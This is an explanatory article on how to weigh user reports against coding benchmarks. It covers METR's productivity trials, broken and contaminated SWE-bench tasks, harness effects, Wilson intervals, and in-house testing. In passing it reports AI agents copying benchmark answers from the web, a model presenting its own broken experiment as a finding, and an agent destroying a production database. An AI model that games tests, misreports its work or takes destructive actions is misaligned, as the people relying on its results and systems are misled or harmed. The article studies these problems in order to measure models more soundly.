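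The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each on average. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including the time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. The researchers measured

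S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time.

| Who estimated it | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists, before the results | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, before the results | −38% |
| The programmers, before starting | −24% |
| The programmers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

For a task that takes two hours without AI, the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 96 minutes, but the trial's estimate is 143 minutes.

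The slowdown may have been tiny, since its 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict reviewers and maintainers who knew them very well. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, their impressions right after doing the work themselves would have been wrong by more than 20 points.

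METR (2026) published an update in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

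Leaving out the tasks where AI saves the most time can hide most of its benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the programmer leaves out the last task, the measured saving is zero.

People's own estimates have become much more optimistic. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. That estimate doesn't contradict the trial, which measured speed in a different group of people. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

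A user's report that AI made them faster is weak evidence unless they timed the work, because they are guessing how long it would have taken without AI. A report that the build failed is much better evidence, because the user saw the result on the screen.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python bugs on which AI companies quoted their scores for years, shows how a careful benchmark can go wrong. Three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company dropped it.

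OpenAI had re-examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a detail that the description didn't mention. One bug report asks a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a correct fix with another function name fails.
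- In 26 tasks, the tests checked things nobody had asked for. One original fix in the mathematics library SymPy had repaired three bugs, and the task described only one of them.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, not to the whole set. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%.

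Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July 2026, or about 480 of 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed some of the unstated details, and some of the tasks may be less broken than OpenAI thinks. It may also have seen the answers during training.

OpenAI found signs of this contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release.

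To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 rounds. Every model recalled some of the tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases.

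Contamination probably affects the comparison between languages. Opus 5 scored 6.5 points higher on these Python tasks than on SWE-bench Multilingual, and some of that gap could come from Python fixes that appeared more often in its training data. The Python tasks also cover a narrow range of code. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django.

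OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks and human engineers counted 249.

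The faults in SWE-bench Pro can raise or lower a score. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best model solved about 587 tasks, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. This makes Opus 5's 79.2% on the benchmark hard to interpret, and adding back the broken tasks wouldn't correct it.

### The same model in different harnesses

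A score also belongs to the harness. A Stanford copy of the results from *Multi-SWE-bench* lists these average scores for three models in three harnesses:

| Model | Agentless | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.4% | 49.8% | 57.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 49.3% | 35.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 25.7% | 29.4% |

In OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than twice as many tasks as o3-mini, but in Agentless o3-mini was slightly ahead. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps. The other two harnesses let the model choose its next action, and that freedom may suit some models better than others. The data covers only a third of the possible combinations of system and task, so the harnesses may not have faced exactly the same tasks.

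*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest study of this problem. It covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks in code, web browsing, science and customer service. Before it, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness, so most published comparisons mixed differences between models with differences between harnesses.

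Some of their findings apply equally to a user's report:

- A higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in the majority of runs. A user who turns the setting up and gets worse code isn't necessarily imagining it.
- Some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without notice. Services that resell access may also supply a compressed version by default, so a user can name the model correctly and still have used a different one.
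- Some agents searched the web for the benchmark and copied the answer instead of doing the task. The pass rate alone doesn't reveal this, and the researchers found it by having a model read the logs.
- One ready-made harness leaked test data to the model. The researchers noticed only after paying for the runs, and threw the results out.

These results are for 2025 models, but harnesses still affect scores. Sharma and colleagues, who tested agents on esoteric languages, list SWE-bench Verified scores of 79.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.8% for Kimi K2.5. When the SWE-bench team ran both models with one simple agent and the same prompt in February 2026, the scores were 75.6% and 71.4%. Epoch AI, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it made major improvements to its own harness that month, so a later score may be higher for that reason alone.

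### What a few tries can show

If a model succeeds in all three of a user's tries, the observed success rate is 100%. The true rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of similar tries, could be a lot lower. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

The Wilson interval is a common choice for small numbers. If s is the observed share of successes and n the number of tries, a true rate p fits the result when

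|s − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With three successes in three tries, s is 1, so the condition becomes 1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 3). Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 1.28p, so p is at least 1 / 2.28, or about 44%.

Solving the condition for any s and n gives the two ends of the interval:

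(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a hypothetical model solved 40 of the 43 Rust tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, s would be 0.930, and the formula would give (0.975 ± 0.088) / 1.089, or about 81% to 98%.

| Result | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–56% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44–100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 40 of 43 | 93% | 81–98% |
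| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 290 of 300 | 97% | 94–98% |

If a user calls a model "good at Go and useless at Bazel" after three successes in Go and three failures in Bazel, the two intervals overlap between 44% and 56%. The user may have seen a real difference or been unlucky with Bazel. Three tries are also too few for the formula to be accurate, and a stricter method moves the lower end of the Go interval from 44% to 29%.

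Company announcements can have the same problem. In *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, a post from the data company Snorkel AI, Sobel (2026) reports that the success rate on 26 tasks rose from 53% with the older model to 71% with the newer one. That is about 14 tasks against 18, with intervals of roughly 36–71% and 50–83%. The comparison is somewhat stronger than the overlap suggests because both models faced the same tasks. Sobel also reports that mid-run terminal crashes nearly disappeared, which makes a real improvement more believable.

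The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the tasks the reader cares about. Tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse on the Go tasks from Caddy than on the other Go tasks, so the 42 Go tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual provide less information than 42 unrelated ones would. Three attempts at the same bug provide hardly any information about how well the model writes Go beyond that bug.

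### Work that the evaluators needed done

Some tests fall between a user's impression and a benchmark score because they combine real work and expert judgment with a fixed set of tasks and a written standard.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

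At Epoch, work that meets 65% of the requirements goes back for revision, and the missing parts may be the hardest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. A check that only looked for a completed experiment could easily have passed it. Epoch's average also leaves out some work that models already do well, because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 mostly got it right the first time.

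Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. With so few tasks, one or two bad results could account for several of those points. Still, the gap is a good reason not to choose a model for a particular job by its overall rank.

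An overall benchmark score can hide a difference that matters to programmers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software part.

OpenAI has published figures for its own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help:

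| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied with the type of work. Agents finished 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. These results resemble a user's claim that a model is good at one thing and useless at another, but they come with a date and numbers. OpenAI's code for running models is private and has to be very fast, which may partly explain the low figure.

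The figures are estimates from a company that sells these agents, and they are easy to misread. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a TechRadar article (Udinmwen, 2026), says in its summary that agents fail 75% of coding tasks of this kind. But that 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, and such help might take a minute or a day.

### What reports catch and what benchmarks catch

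Users report problems that don't lower a benchmark's pass rate, such as outdated SwiftUI code and slow Rust builds. Their reports are also the main source of evidence on Bazel, companies' internal languages, and interfaces too new to appear in any benchmark.

User reports can also reveal rare disasters that a benchmark misses. When something never happens in n independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so an agent that makes no destructive mistake in 36 attempts might still make one in every 12. Alexey Grigorev's account of losing a production database shows that an agent can cause such a loss and how it happens, but not how often.

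A user's report is generally better evidence of what kind of mistake a model makes than of how often it makes it. For example, a reader can check whether a model still writes `ObservableObject` by asking it for a slider, but can't check a claim that it gets Swift wrong "half the time".

Benchmarks include routine cases, such as a missing Bazel dependency that an agent fixes in a minute. Users rarely report these because people tend to post about triumphs and catastrophes. A benchmark also gives each model the same tasks, whereas two users who disagree have usually done different work. Benchmarks can also find faults that a user would never see, such as a Go program that loses an addition under load or a cloud permission that is too broad.

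Benchmarks become less useful once models solve nearly everything in them, because the remaining failures reflect the benchmark's faults more than the models' abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure. Stricter scoring can create new problems. In SWE Refactor Bench, for example, a single failed check could reduce the score of an otherwise perfect run to zero.

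When a user's report conflicts with a benchmark score, the most likely explanation is that they concern different models, harnesses or tasks. If those match, a well-built benchmark is better evidence of how often a model succeeds, while a detailed report is more informative about what happens when it fails.

### Testing a model on your own repository

A team that wants to know whether a model can handle its Bazel files or Terraform modules can find out in a few days by testing it on tasks from the project's history. Using private code removes most of the risk of contamination.

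1. **Collect about 30 tasks of one kind.** Take consecutive changes from the history, such as the last 30 that touched a BUILD file, and skip only those that make no sense out of context. Picking interesting ones would bias the result. To compare Go with Bazel, collect 30 of each.
2. **Restore the project to its state before each change.** Delete the later Git history and block internet access except for documentation, because an agent may otherwise find the original fix.
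3. **Write the request as a colleague would receive it.** Include conventions that a new employee would hear about, such as which build tags a release needs.
4. **Prepare hidden checks.** The original change should pass them and the old code should fail. Then try a second correct solution with different names and structure. If it fails, the checks are too strict, which was the most common fault in SWE-bench Verified.
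5. **Go beyond a successful build.** For Bazel, build everything that depends on the changed target. For Terraform, reject any plan that deletes something unexpectedly. For Kubernetes, start the system from the submitted files in an empty cluster.
6. **Fix the conditions and write them down.** Record the exact model name, harness version, reasoning setting, time limit and date.
7. **Run each task three times from a fresh copy.** A task that the agent solves once in three attempts isn't one to hand over without review.
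8. **Read some of the results.** Look at all the failures, since a few will be the test's fault, and at ten or so of the successes to see whether a reviewer would accept them.

More tasks are worth more than more repeats. If B is the variance in difficulty between tasks, W the variance between attempts at one task, n the number of tasks and k the number of attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

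B/n + W/(n × k)

Repeated attempts reduce only the variance within tasks (W), not the variance between tasks (B). Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% on the other half. Then B is 0.09 and W is 0.15. With 30 runs, the standard error is about 12 points for 10 tasks with three attempts each, but about 9 points for 30 tasks with one attempt each. Running those 30 tasks three times each reduces it to about 7 points. Because repeats don't reduce B, entering these 90 runs into the Wilson formula as n = 90 would understate the uncertainty. A cautious choice is to use only the first attempt at each task, with n = 30.

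You can compare two models by giving them the same tasks and counting those that only one of them solved. Suppose model A solves 24 of 30 tasks and model B solves 18, with eight solved only by A and two only by B. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time, so this is a weak reason to prefer A. If A costs five times as much, it would be sensible to run 30 more tasks before deciding.

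The runs may be cheap. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. At that rate, 90 runs would cost about $170. Long tasks with the strongest models of late 2026 can cost far more, and the engineers' time for writing the checks will usually cost more still. But the team can reuse the checks to run the same tasks on the next model and compare the results directly.
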